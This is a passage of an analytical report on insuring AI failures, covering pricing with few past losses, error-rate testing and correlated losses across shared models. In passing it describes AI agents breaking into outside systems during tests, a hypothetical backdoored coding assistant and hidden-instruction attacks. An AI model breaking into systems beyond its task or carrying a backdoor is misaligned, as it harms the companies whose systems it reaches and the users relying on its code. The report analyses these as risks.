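Not everyone in the industry thinks AI has created a new kind of risk. *The Evolving Landscape of AI Insurance* (Lior, 2025) quotes Daniel Woods of the cyber insurer Coalition, who has seen "marginal developments in threat actor behaviour, but not fundamental changes in cyber risk". It also quotes Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurance specialist Armilla, who says "the risks are not new, but their source is". Woods is talking about attacks, while Ramakrishnan's remark also covers the mistakes that AI systems make by themselves.

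Recent attacks mostly support Woods. In early 2026 a criminal used AI tools to compromise more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in at least 55 countries, but got in through weak passwords and a lack of two-factor authentication, both of which firms already knew how to fix. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* finds that AI has made attacks faster and cheaper without changing what they look like. It cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails written by AI than on traditional ones.

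A familiar kind of attack can still become more expensive to insure. Not every click causes a loss, but if more emails succeed, claims are likely to become more frequent and premiums will have to rise. Woods's remark also predates Claude Mythos, the model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic previewed in April 2026. Coalition has since called Mythos "a real inflection" in *After Mythos*, but maintains that cyber risk remains insurable.

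Woods's remark is about cyber risk, so it could be true without weakening the study's claim. Even if AI has barely changed what attackers do, an insurer can't use that to assess the risk of a chatbot misinforming a customer, which can happen without an attacker.

Ramakrishnan's argument is the more direct challenge, and the Air Canada and Deloitte cases support it, because companies misinformed customers long before chatbots and consultants could already invent sources without AI. Existing law also offers some precedent. McCarthy Tétrault regards the Air Canada ruling as an incremental step and compares it with a 1972 American case in which a court held an insurance company to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

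Even if AI risks are not new, cyber insurance may not cover them. Ramakrishnan said in 2024 that cyber policies do not necessarily cover AI problems "because there's no breach event" (Armilla, 2024). On that point he agrees with the study. He has a commercial interest in both claims, since Armilla sells separate AI liability policies with limits of up to $25 million. Armilla benefits most if AI risks are familiar enough to insure but missing from the policies firms already have.

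In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch take the opposite view, that generative and agentic AI have "fundamentally changed the risk landscape" because systems that once made statistical predictions now plan and act. The break-ins by Claude and the OpenAI model are the best evidence for this. An employee who exceeds their authority is a rough precedent, but an employer does not expect someone hired to take a test to break into another company's systems for the answers. Hidden instructions are only partly new, since they use an old kind of fraud on software instead of a person.

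Ramakrishnan's description is the better one for most of the losses so far. Those losses still aren't easy to insure, because an insurer's price depends on how often a loss happens, which depends on its cause. Decades of claims against consultants show how often people make costly mistakes in reports, but not how often GPT-4o will invent a citation or the consultant will fail to notice.

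## Setting a price when there are few past losses

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen, but most AI failures have produced few claims on which to base an estimate. The insurer can still quote a price, but the less it knows, the wider the range of prices it could defend.

### Known and unknown odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re applied his distinction to AI and cyber insurance, using a two-urn example borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg, who argued in 1961 that people prefer known odds to unknown ones. The first urn holds one amber marble and 19 blue ones. A bet that pays $100 if the next marble is amber wins one time in 20, so it is worth $5. The second urn also holds 20 marbles, each amber or blue, but frosted glass hides the colours,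 so the same bet could be worth anything from nothing to $100.

Gen Re then imagines an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies and $150 million in yearly premiums. Each year, about 2% of its customers have a contained incident, such as ransomware on one network, at an average cost of $250,000. That makes 200 claims a year, costing $50 million in total, and the insurer knows both figures from its own records. Gen Re also supposes that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and that someone has tampered with the underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such a loss, so none can estimate its frequency.

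Gen Re's solution is to rely on the contract instead of the price. Each policy pays up to $2 million, so the backdoor could cost the insurer as much as $8 billion. If the wording limits payment for this kind of event to $100,000 per policy, the maximum falls to $400 million, however likely the event is. But a firm with $2 million of damage would then recover only 5% of it. Insurers can also offer less cover overall. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover for emerging AI risks as its potential lawsuits might require, and gives the lack of reliable data as one reason for insurers' caution.

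Gen Re's argument gives the study only limited support, because Gen Re treats AI and cyber risk alike. It distinguishes everyday incidents from catastrophes, and cyber insurers face both. But cyber insurers can price the everyday incidents, which insurers of AI failures often cannot do yet.

The urn example also makes uncertainty look more permanent than it is. Someone who kept drawing from the frosted urn, replacing the marble each time, would gradually learn what was in it. After 100 draws without an amber marble, the urn would be very unlikely to contain any. For an insurer, each policy-year (one policy in force for one year) is like a draw.

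### What a record without losses proves

Suppose an insurer has covered AI failures for 1,000 policy-years without a single loss. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for the insurer to have been lucky. If the yearly chance of a loss is p, and losses are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 policy-years without one is (1 − p)^1,000. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which such luck would happen only 5% of the time:

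(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3% a year

For a loss of $10 million, the fair premium, meaning the expected loss alone, is therefore anywhere from near zero to about $30,000. More years without a loss would narrow the range:

| Policy-years without a loss | Highest plausible yearly rate | Highest fair premium for a $10 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | $150,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $30,000 |
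| 10,000 | 0.03% | $3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | $300 |

A single claim in the first 1,000 policy-years would raise the upper limit from $30,000 to about $47,000.

Competition makes a wide range of loss estimates more dangerous. If five insurers study the same record and quote different premiums, the customer will probably choose the cheapest insurer, which is the one most likely to have underestimated the risk. More cautious insurers then have to cut their prices or lose the business.

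Cyber insurers have far more data on past losses. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* draws on claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders. A loss that hits only one firm in 10,000 each year would occur about 11 times a year in a group that size.

AI insurers can borrow some of this data to estimate the cost of a loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, takes cost components from cyber claims and types of failure from software companies' reports on their own breakdowns, but does not use either to estimate how often agents fail. That seems right, since notifying customers of a data leak costs about the same whether a hacker or an agent caused it, but hackers and agents may cause leaks at very different rates.

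Insurers can also price events that have not happened. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise helps more with estimating severity than frequency, because an insurer can work out the damage a bomb would do to a particular office block without knowing how likely a bomb is.

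### Why past losses go out of date

The 0.3% limit assumes that the risk stayed the same throughout the 1,000 policy-years. An insurer with 200 policies needs five years to collect that many, and ChatGPT did not exist five years ago. If only the AI systems from the latest year resemble those its customers use now, the insurer has 200 relevant policy-years, and the highest fair premium rises to about $150,000.

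A supplier can replace the model behind a product in the middle of a policy year. The customer can also put the same model to a new use or give it more autonomy. If a chatbot that only answered questions about refunds last year can issue them this year, a mistake that used to cause a complaint now costs money. After changes like these, old data can understate the risk, but it can also overstate it because newer models may make fewer mistakes.

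The mix of reported incidents has already changed. MIT tracks reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and uses a language model to classify them. Between 2021 and 2025, the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of all reports. The number of failures from weak capability may still have grown, because MIT's yearly count of all incidents rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025. Even if the share of these failures had halved over those two years, their number would have risen by about a quarter.

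Cyber data goes out of date too as attackers adapt. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) links AI to faster and larger attacks and to a rise in the incidents businesses report. But cyber insurers usually learn of losses quickly, because a ransomware victim needs help within days, and they can raise prices at the next renewal. Claims over bad advice can take much longer. The Air Canada ruling came 15 months after the chatbot's mistake. In that time, a company could have replaced its chatbot more than once, so the insurer would be learning about a system no longer in use.

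### What incident databases and lawsuits miss

In September 2026 Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that they examined 713 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and 249 lawsuits from a separate litigation database. Misinformation or deepfakes were involved in 599 of the incidents (84%), and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) accused AI developers of violating intellectual property rights or training their models improperly.

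That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for everything else, including costly mistakes by a company's own AI system. Some of the 599 incidents may also be such mistakes, because that category includes false content. Even so, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) points out that companies that use AI without developing it hardly appear in the data. These companies are also the most likely to buy cover for AI failures, so an insurer pricing a policy for a bank's loan-approval system would learn little from either the incident or the lawsuit figures.

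A bigger problem is that neither set shows a rate. An insurer needs the number of losses per policy per year, and nobody knows how many AI systems ran without trouble while the 713 incidents happened. MIT's count grew about two and a half times between 2023 and 2025, but if businesses' use of AI grew faster, the number of incidents per use fell.

Incident databases depend on public reports, so they probably overrepresent deepfakes of well-known people and miss errors that companies quietly fix. The databases are also a poor guide to cost. In *Mapping the unknown*, Alfi and Cone (2026) argue that nobody knows the financial impact of AI incidents because nobody tracks and measures them consistently.

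The results also depend heavily on the categories. *Visible to the Court* (2026), which also draws on the AI Incident Database, puts only 8.5% of incidents under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and 26% under safety, failures and limitations. Its categories differ so much from RAND's that an insurer could not combine the two studies' figures.

*Visible to the Court* then compares the incidents with US federal court opinions. The 261 safety failures and limitations have no clear counterpart in the opinions, and discrimination and unequal performance make up 15% of incidents but less than 5% of opinions. The missing incidents may still have caused harm. Many disputes end in a settlement, and others go to state courts or arbitration. If a company's AI agent pays the wrong supplier, the company may absorb the loss without suing anyone.

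Even the number of lawsuits is uncertain. *Gallagher Re*, an article about a report by the reinsurance broker of that name, reports more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times as many as RAND examined. Insurers also need to know how much defendants eventually pay, not just how much the lawsuits demand.

### AI losses in claims files

Insurers' own claims files do record what they paid. In November 2026 Allianz Commercial published *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*, the report behind its argument that many AI losses sit under other labels. It sorts AI losses into four categories, which a press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), describes:

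- Direct losses, where an AI system's own error is the main cause of harm.
- Related losses, where AI matters but the loss comes from a wider legal or management problem. The main example is "AI washing", when a company exaggerates what its AI can do and shareholders sue.
- Accelerated losses, where AI helps criminals to attack or deceive.
- Dependency losses, where something else goes wrong first, and reliance on AI makes the damage worse or longer-lasting.

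Direct losses fit the definition of AI failure best. One of Allianz's examples is a truck crash in which the victim claimed that a driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in its blind spot. Allianz expects such crash cases and AI-washing suits to cost insurers about $100 million, which Hinton takes to mean $100 million each. With cases that large, one more or one fewer could greatly change the average claim.

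Dependency losses are harder to classify. When an outage hit a large retailer's supply chain platform, its AI tools for forecasting and stock control also went down, and its warehouses had to work on paper. Michael Daum of Allianz told Hinton that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. An insurer might reasonably file the claim under cyber, but would then have no record of what the dependence on AI cost.

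AI washing is one of the most visible sources of claims, but those claims are a poor guide to how often AI systems fail. US shareholders filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. These cases are mostly about what executives told investors or failed to tell them. Insurers that used all AI-related claims to price AI failures would be charging partly for misleading statements.

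Coalition's figures on chatbots have the same limitation. It reviewed nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023–25 and found that 5% of the web privacy claims involved chatbots, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. That is at most about ten claims. They alleged that chatbot providers had intercepted conversations without consent, not that the chatbots had given wrong answers.

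Professional liability claims may be more informative. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriters see rising losses as lawyers adopt AI. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers financial harm that a firm's faulty service or product causes its customers. If AI invents a citation that ends up in a court filing, that is an AI failure, but the insurer may record it only as a lawyer's mistake.

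Even with better labels, claims files would be incomplete because they leave out losses that no policy covers, losses too small to claim for, and losses that have happened but not yet led to a claim. Allianz's *AI Risk* warns that losses tend to lag behind adoption. Allianz sells insurance and so has a commercial interest in this warning, but it is a good reason not to treat today's low number of claims as proof of low risk. It does not show how large future losses will be.

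*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends adding public reports and near misses to claims and litigation data. That would provide more examples, but it would not show how many systems worked.

### Measuring errors before anyone claims

A test provides that missing count, because the tester decides how many cases to run. Suppose an AI system processes 10,000 test cases with known answers and gets 50 wrong. Its error rate is 0.5%, and if the errors are independent, the 95% margin of error is:

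1.96 × √(0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 0.36% and 0.64%. If a customer runs 100,000 cases a year and each error costs $200, the expected annual loss is $100,000, and the range is about $72,000 to $128,000. The insurer can calculate this without any past claims, but it needs a good estimate of what an error costs. The test does not supply that estimate, because staff will catch some errors before they do any harm.

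In this respect, some AI failures are easier to price than cyber attacks. An insurer can probe a company's defences, but it can't run 10,000 trials to measure how often criminals will attack. Allianz stresses that errors are inherent in AI, even in well-designed systems. This can help insurers set a price, because frequent errors are much easier to measure than rare ones.

### Munich Re's performance cover

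Munich Re has sold insurance against poor AI performance since 2018, when it covered a fraud-detection model. The product, aiSure, now covers companies that sell AI and companies that use it. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. First, the insurer examines how the customer built the model and looks for problems such as unrepresentative training data, poor monitoring or risky updates. It then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The premium depends on the model's quality and the stability of its performance, though Munich Re gives no formula.

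Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, low-cost errors. Carrier Management (2022) describes a policy backing software that predicts the health of electric-car batteries, which manufacturers otherwise remove and test by hand. In another Munich Re example, a bank replaces its property valuers with an AI model, and Munich Re pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. That policy is harder to price because the insurer needs an error rate for human valuers as well as for the model.

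Some policies are based on a performance guarantee. Michael Berger of Munich Re told Emerj that users should be able to expect an error rate below a certain threshold. Mosaic Insurance now offers up to €15 million of this cover with Munich Re. It pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target, even without a cyberattack or an outage, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* describes it as an addition to cyber and technology E&O policies, which continue to cover outages, data breaches and negligent deployment.

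The threshold determines what the insurer has to predict. Suppose the system with the 0.5% error rate comes with a guarantee that errors will stay below 1%. In 10,000 real cases, the insurer expects 50 errors and pays only if there are at least 100. Bad luck alone would almost never double the number, so a payout would almost certainly mean that the system had become worse or its work had changed. The premium therefore depends mainly on how likely such a change is, which a single test can't measure. This explains why Munich Re looks at monitoring, updates and stability as well as accuracy.

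A policy that paid for every error would be easier to price but less useful. The customer already expects to lose about $100,000 a year, and it would also have to pay the insurer's expenses to be reimbursed for that fairly predictable cost.

### Where the test estimate fails

Slides on insuring AI models from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe two ways in which real use can differ from the test. In the first, called covariate shift, the system receives a different mix of cases. Suppose 90% of the test cases were routine, with an error rate of 0.2%, and 10% were unusual, with an error rate of 3.2%. Together they give the 0.5% error rate in the example. If unusual cases rise to 40% of the work, the overall rate becomes 1.4%, although the model has not changed. The expected loss rises from $100,000 to $280,000, far outside the margin of error, which accounts for chance in drawing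 the sample but not for a change in the mix of cases.

The second problem is concept drift, which occurs when the right answer to the same question changes. A valuation model trained during a property boom may keep predicting boom prices after the market falls. A bank that uses it would then overvalue many houses at once.

Clustered errors also make the test less informative. Suppose the 10,000 test cases come from 200 document templates, with 50 cases each, and the system gets every case from a template right or every one wrong. The 50 errors are then one failure in 200 independent trials. The estimate is still 0.5%, but the 95% range widens to between about 0.01% and 2.8%. On the same 100,000 cases a year, the expected loss could be from about $3,000 to more than $500,000. If the same fault affects many customers, the insurer's claims will be clustered too.

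Rare and expensive failures are the hardest to find by testing. If a system handles 100,000 cases a year, a one-in-a-million error that costs $10 million would add $1 million to the expected annual loss, ten times as much as all the ordinary errors combined. A test of 10,000 cases would have a 99% chance of missing it.

AI agents make this a practical problem, because their worst actions may be both rare and costly. If an agent broke into outside systems in ordinary use as often as Claude did in Anthropic's security exercises, about once in 47,000 runs, 10,000 test runs would include no break-ins about four times in five. The insurer could then conclude only that the break-in rate was probably below 0.03% per run. An agent that carries out 100,000 tasks a year could still commit up to 30 break-ins a year within that limit.

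## Failures that hit many policyholders at once

An insurer could know exactly how often AI systems fail and still go bankrupt if too many of the failures came in the same year. The earlier example of 1,000 firms hit by a single fault is an extreme case. Real losses are usually less correlated, but even a weak correlation can cancel most of the benefit of pooling.

### Why a weak link matters

The correlation between the losses on two policies, r, is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always happen together. Suppose an insurer has n policies, the loss on each has the same variance s² (a measure of how widely it varies around its average), and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of the average loss per policy is then:

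s² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

Selling more policies shrinks 1/n towards zero, but the variance never falls below s² × r.

If each policy has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $10,000 per policy, whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shows how far the average loss tends to stray from that figure:

| Correlation | Standard deviation with 10,000 policies | Standard deviation with 1 million policies |
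|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 0.001 | $3,300 | $3,100 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

With 10,000 independent policies, the insurer expects 100 claims and will usually get close to that number. If the correlation between policies' claims is only 0.01, the standard deviation is as large as the expected loss, and the 10,000 policies spread risk no better than about 100 independent ones. Making the pool 100 times bigger barely reduces the standard deviation relative to the expected loss.

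A correlation of 0.01 could arise from a rare fault in a shared AI model. In 99 years out of 100, each firm has a 0.9% chance of a loss, and the insurer gets about 90 claims. In the other year, the fault raises the chance to 10.9%, and the insurer gets about 1,090 claims costing $1.09 billion. If each firm pays a premium of $15,000, the insurer collects $150 million and needs about $940 million from elsewhere to survive that year. Investors who keep that money available will want a return. At 10% a year, that return is $94 million, or $9,400 per policy, which raises the premium to $24,400 even though the expected loss is the same.

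The insurer's own records would probably not reveal the danger. If each year has a 1% chance of being bad, there is about an 82% chance (0.99^20) that twenty years of claims include no bad year, and the losses would then look independent.

The correlation alone also doesn't determine how bad the worst year could be. The correlation would still be 0.01 if the chance of a loss were almost 2% in half of all years and almost zero in the others. Each bad year would then have about 200 claims instead of 1,090. To tell these cases apart, the insurer has to know what links its customers.

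Insurers already cover some linked losses, such as hurricane damage. A reinsurer can hold some of the same capital against both hurricanes and AI failures, because the two are unlikely to happen in the same year. The real extra cost might therefore be well below $9,400. Linked losses make cover more expensive or narrower, but they don't by themselves make it unavailable.

### Shared suppliers and shared mistakes

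In *The AI resilience challenge*, published on 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St.Gallen describe two ways for AI losses to spread, both of which raise r. Cueto (2026) summarises them in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption can affect them all. Correlation, in the researchers' narrower sense, means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, design or behaviour, even without a common provider or an outage.

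Concentration can be hard to see because two firms may buy AI products from different companies without knowing that both products run on the same model or cloud service, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. But someone with enough information could trace the connection.

AI failures can be correlated even when the affected companies have no shared supplier to trace. If two banks use valuation models from unrelated developers, and both models keep predicting boom prices after the market falls, both banks lend too much. Such a pattern may become visible only when complaints, claims or lawsuits pile up at different companies, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026).

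An insurer can reduce concentration by selling to customers of different AI providers. Suppose its 10,000 policyholders are split equally among five providers, with a correlation of 0.01 between customers of the same provider and none between customers of different ones. The standard deviation falls from $10,000 to about $4,600. If customers of different providers have a correlation of 0.005 because their models make similar mistakes, the standard deviation falls only to about $7,800, so the insurer loses more than half of the reduction.

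Developers use the same standard tests, called benchmarks, to measure their models. Ed Pocock, head of cyber security at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, is concerned that when these tests cover only a narrow set of behaviours, attempts to raise scores can make separate models more alike (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

Relying on AI can also make people's mistakes more similar. In *The Flattening*, an entry for a Cambridge risk prize, Hatmi (2026) argues that employees defer to AI even when it is wrong, and that generative AI improves the average decision but exposes an organisation to rare, extreme losses. The same can happen across an insurer's pool. If AI halved each firm's chance of a loss to 0.5% but raised the correlation between firms' losses from 0 to 0.01, the expected loss would fall to $5,000, but the standard deviation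 would rise from $1,000 to about $7,100, making the insurer's total losses much harder to predict.

### What 50 interviews can show

The Zurich and St.Gallen report draws on 50 interviews held between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. The interviewees worked in fields including insurance, technology, cybersecurity and law. The team then sorted AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the researchers.

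| Zone | Kind of risk | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover | A chatbot misstates a refund policy |
| 2 | Risks with identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once | A model provider has an outage |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability or decision pathways | An agent pays the wrong supplier and nobody can work out why |
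| 4 | Systemic risks whose scale and causes are very hard to determine in advance | Many separately built models have the same unknown flaw |

Risks can move between zones as companies adopt more AI, improve their controls or get better at recovering. The first zone also limits the journal study's claim, since Zurich accepts that existing products can in principle cover some AI failures.

Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how a failure might spread, but they can't measure how often that happens or what it costs. Netzwoche notes that the zones come with no failure probabilities. An insurer needs to know whether the correlation is closer to 0.01 or 0.0001. At 0.0001, the standard deviation in the 10,000-policy example is about $1,400, and pooling works almost normally. Experts could agree that shared weaknesses exist and still be unable to tell which number is closer. Because 72% of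 the interviewees work for the same insurer, their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among people from 50 different companies.

The researchers suggest some early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable: rising premiums, lower limits, more exclusions and tougher documentation requirements. Cyber insurance showed little sign of this in 2026. US prices were falling, and Cueto cites an August Reuters report that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policy wording applied to AI instead of excluding it. This is only mildly reassuring, because competition can hold prices down while a risk grows.

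### Shared providers are not new

Aon has warned about the concentration of risk from failures at major technology providers, as Visavadia (2026) reported on 13 November in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*. Gallagher Re had raised a similar concern in March. Its white paper, *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* (Hill and Pocock), says that AI-specific liabilities differ from cyber events. According to Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the paper argues that a flaw in a widely used foundation model could cause losses across industries and countries at once, whereas natural catastrophes have clearer limits in space and time.

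An insurer that covers houses in Florida can balance them with houses in Japan, because one hurricane won't hit both. In a report described in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry* (Si, 2026), Lockton Re (another reinsurance broker) and Armilla argue that this doesn't work for AI when policyholders in different regions and industries run nearly identical systems. They are right about geography, but an insurer could try to spread its policies across AI models instead. How well that works depends on how many good models there are and how similar their mistakes are.

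These brokers all earn money from arranging insurance or reinsurance, and Armilla sells AI cover. Baiju Devani, Armilla's chief technology officer, co-wrote the report with Lockton Re. He says in a Lockton notice that the challenge is "not whether AI will create systemic risk events, but when", but the losses so far do not justify that certainty.

The main loss figure in this debate comes from a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider. Rosanes gives an industry estimate of $5 billion to $15 billion in losses, and says Munich Re cited the outage as evidence of the danger of relying on a few shared providers. The upper figure is about equal to a year of worldwide cyber premiums, but it estimates losses, not insurance payouts. Rosanes describes the event only as a provider outage, so the figure does not measure the cost of an AI failure.

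The nearest precedent is the 2024 outage, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. It was not an AI failure, but it showed that one supplier's ordinary mistake, with no attacker, can disrupt companies in many places at once. Cyber insurers already face this concentration of risk, so it is not unique to AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), the broker Gallagher Re thinks reliance on a few model providers mirrors the existing concern about cloud services.

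Zurich also sees much continuity between AI and cyber risk. Its white paper *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation* applies the same approach to both, from risks that insurers can quantify to those that remain beyond commercial insurance. In a related article, *How to navigate a safe AI transformation*, Zurich says that new technologies "rarely create entirely new risks" but can introduce exposures that are harder to measure. An insurer can therefore use its framework for cyber accumulation, which is the build-up of many claims from one event or shared cause, but may still need different estimates for AI.

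Some of Aon's concerns go beyond AI failures. In an earlier statement that Reinsurance News reported, Aon's Kalinich warned of job losses, market volatility and cascading liability claims that insurers might be unable to quantify. AI could cause job losses by working well, so an insurer could not use an estimate of that risk to price cover against AI mistakes.

### The case against a new single point of failure

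Analysts at Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, argued in 2025 that AI alone does not create the single points of failure that worry catastrophe modellers, who simulate disasters to estimate how much insurers could lose. According to *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, the Casualty Actuarial Society's account of their talk, two modelling companies, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed. They thought companies did not use AI widely enough, or depend on it for enough revenue, for its failure to have that effect. They expected AI mainly to make existing kinds of attack more frequent and severe.

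Matthew Berninger, an analyst at Guy Carpenter's parent group, Marsh McLennan, explained how frequent attacks could resemble a single large event. If AI lets a criminal carry out 100 attacks a week instead of 10, an insurer may get many claims in a short time even though no shared technology has failed. Insurers already face such sudden rises in the attack rate in cyber insurance.

The analysts saw some merit in shared AI systems. Berninger compared a model hosted by its provider to a shop, since customers can't get what they need when it closes. ChatGPT reportedly went down in 2024 after an attack. A company that downloads a model, such as Meta's Llama, can avoid depending on the provider's service but may bring a bug or backdoor into its own systems. A provider can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas each company has to replace its own downloaded copy.

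Some of this view may now be out of date. Aon's *AI Risk 2026* reports that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, up from 78% the year before. These figures don't measure how much organisations depend on AI. A company that drafts marketing emails with AI loses little when the service goes down, but one whose AI agents process every order may have to stop trading. CyberCube's September 2026 framework includes AI as a possible single point of failure, so CyberCube now considers the scenario worth modelling, whatever its likely cost.

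CyberCube defines a single point of failure as a cyber incident on a shared technology that may disrupt many companies' operations. This definition covers an outage at a model provider, but not separate models that keep running while they make the same mistake. Guy Carpenter could therefore be right about concentration without having answered the concern about correlated mistakes.

### Similar mistakes in separate systems

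Correlation between losses is the more promising reason to treat AI risk differently from cyber risk. Companies with unrelated computer systems can share a weakness, such as poor passwords, but a criminal still has to exploit it. AI systems with a similar flaw can cause losses without an attacker.

Legal citations invented by AI come closest to a real example of a failure that hits many policyholders at once. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's article, such incidents have reached epidemic levels among lawyers and often lead to sanctions. They can happen at unrelated law firms, even ones using different AI products, because language models in general are prone to inventing plausible text.

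Losses can be numerous and similar without being statistically correlated. If lawyers file invented citations at a steady rate, an insurer that knows the rate can pool the losses normally. The danger comes when something like a model update or a fast-spreading new use of AI in the profession makes the rate jump for many firms at once. More claims data would help the insurer estimate the usual rate, but would not prevent such jumps.

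A flaw that leaves systems running also takes longer to notice than an outage. The 2024 failure was obvious because devices stopped working. Anthropic's 2025 bug affected some of Claude's answers for 11 days while the service stayed up. If a system that approves loans had a similar fault, each day's decisions would add to the eventual claims.

The resulting claims may not look related, because Allianz found that insurers record many AI losses under other labels. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* notes that one event can also lead to claims on several policies held by the same company. An insurer that checks for accumulation separately in each type of insurance could miss the shared cause and underestimate its total loss. Cyber insurers have had this problem too, since most of the insured losses from NotPetya came through property policies.

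Recovering from an AI failure may also be harder than recovering from a cyber event. Tom Johansmeyer argues that companies can reverse many of the effects of a cyber event, which makes the maximum loss lower than for other systemic risks. Jess Fung of Guy Carpenter thinks language models may weaken that argument. Fung cites ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. OpenAI could apparently block the claim but not erase the underlying data. This case is weak evidence about catastrophic losses, since it involved one person and blocking the claim may prevent most further harm. Decisions that people have already acted on are a better example, since correcting a faulty medical model does not undo the treatment patients received because of it.

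Insurers have faced correlated losses without a common supplier before. Asbestos led to claims against many separate companies, often decades after exposure. But that precedent comes from liability insurance, and cyber insurers usually learn of a loss much sooner. If AI systems do make similar mistakes that stay hidden for years, insurers will need to borrow from both liability and cyber insurance.

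### The data that would settle it

An insurer would first need to know which foundation model and version each policyholder uses, including models inside products from other suppliers. It would also need to know who hosts the model, what the AI may do without human approval, and how much the policy could pay. For example, Gen Re's $8 billion maximum for the backdoor depends on knowing that 4,000 customers use the same coding assistant. Gallagher Re recommends that reinsurers model correlated risks and set aggregation limits, according to The Royal Gazette. But an insurer can't keep its exposure to one model below a limit unless it knows which customers use that model.

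Insurers relying on a list of suppliers would overstate the danger if most customers could easily do without the AI. Zurich recommends that organisations test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to alternatives or keep critical activities running during a disruption. The results of these tests would help insurers distinguish a company that would lose an hour's work from one that would lose a week's revenue. They would also show whether AI providers are harder to replace than the cloud services that cyber insurers already worry about.

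Testers could measure the correlation between separate models by giving each the same 10,000 realistic tasks. If two models each got 1% wrong and their errors were independent, they would both fail on about one task. If they both failed on 50, they would share half of their 100 errors each. That would be concerning, but the insurer could not use it directly as r, because policyholders use AI for different tasks and not every error causes a claim.

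Pocock says insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether the failures could be correlated across a portfolio. Ordinary benchmark scores do not provide this information. The broker Gallagher Re wants tests that use realistic and hostile inputs and that continue as models change. Independent testers also need access. Gallagher Re's example is Mythos, which Anthropic initially released only to selected partners. Pocock argues that insurers cannot meaningfully price a model that nobody can independently evaluate, and may charge extra for uncertainty instead.

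Claims records would have to include the model, its version and the date of the error, whatever type of policy paid. If two policyholders each had a 1% annual chance of a loss, both would claim in the same year about once in 10,000 years if their losses were independent, and about twice if the losses had a correlation of 0.01. An insurer with 10,000 policies has nearly 50 million pairs to compare, but all of them go through the same good and bad years, so a few quiet years would reveal little about a one-in-100-year fault.

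Model tests and dependency records can show early whether accumulation, the risk of many claims at once, makes AI harder to insure than cyber risk. If AI users can recover as quickly as cloud users, and separate models rarely make the same costly mistakes, accumulation is not a good reason to rate AI as harder to insure. If models from different providers often fail together on tasks that companies no longer check, spreading policies across providers will protect insurers less than it does in cyber insurance.

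## Establishing the cause of a loss, who is liable, and how careful the buyer is

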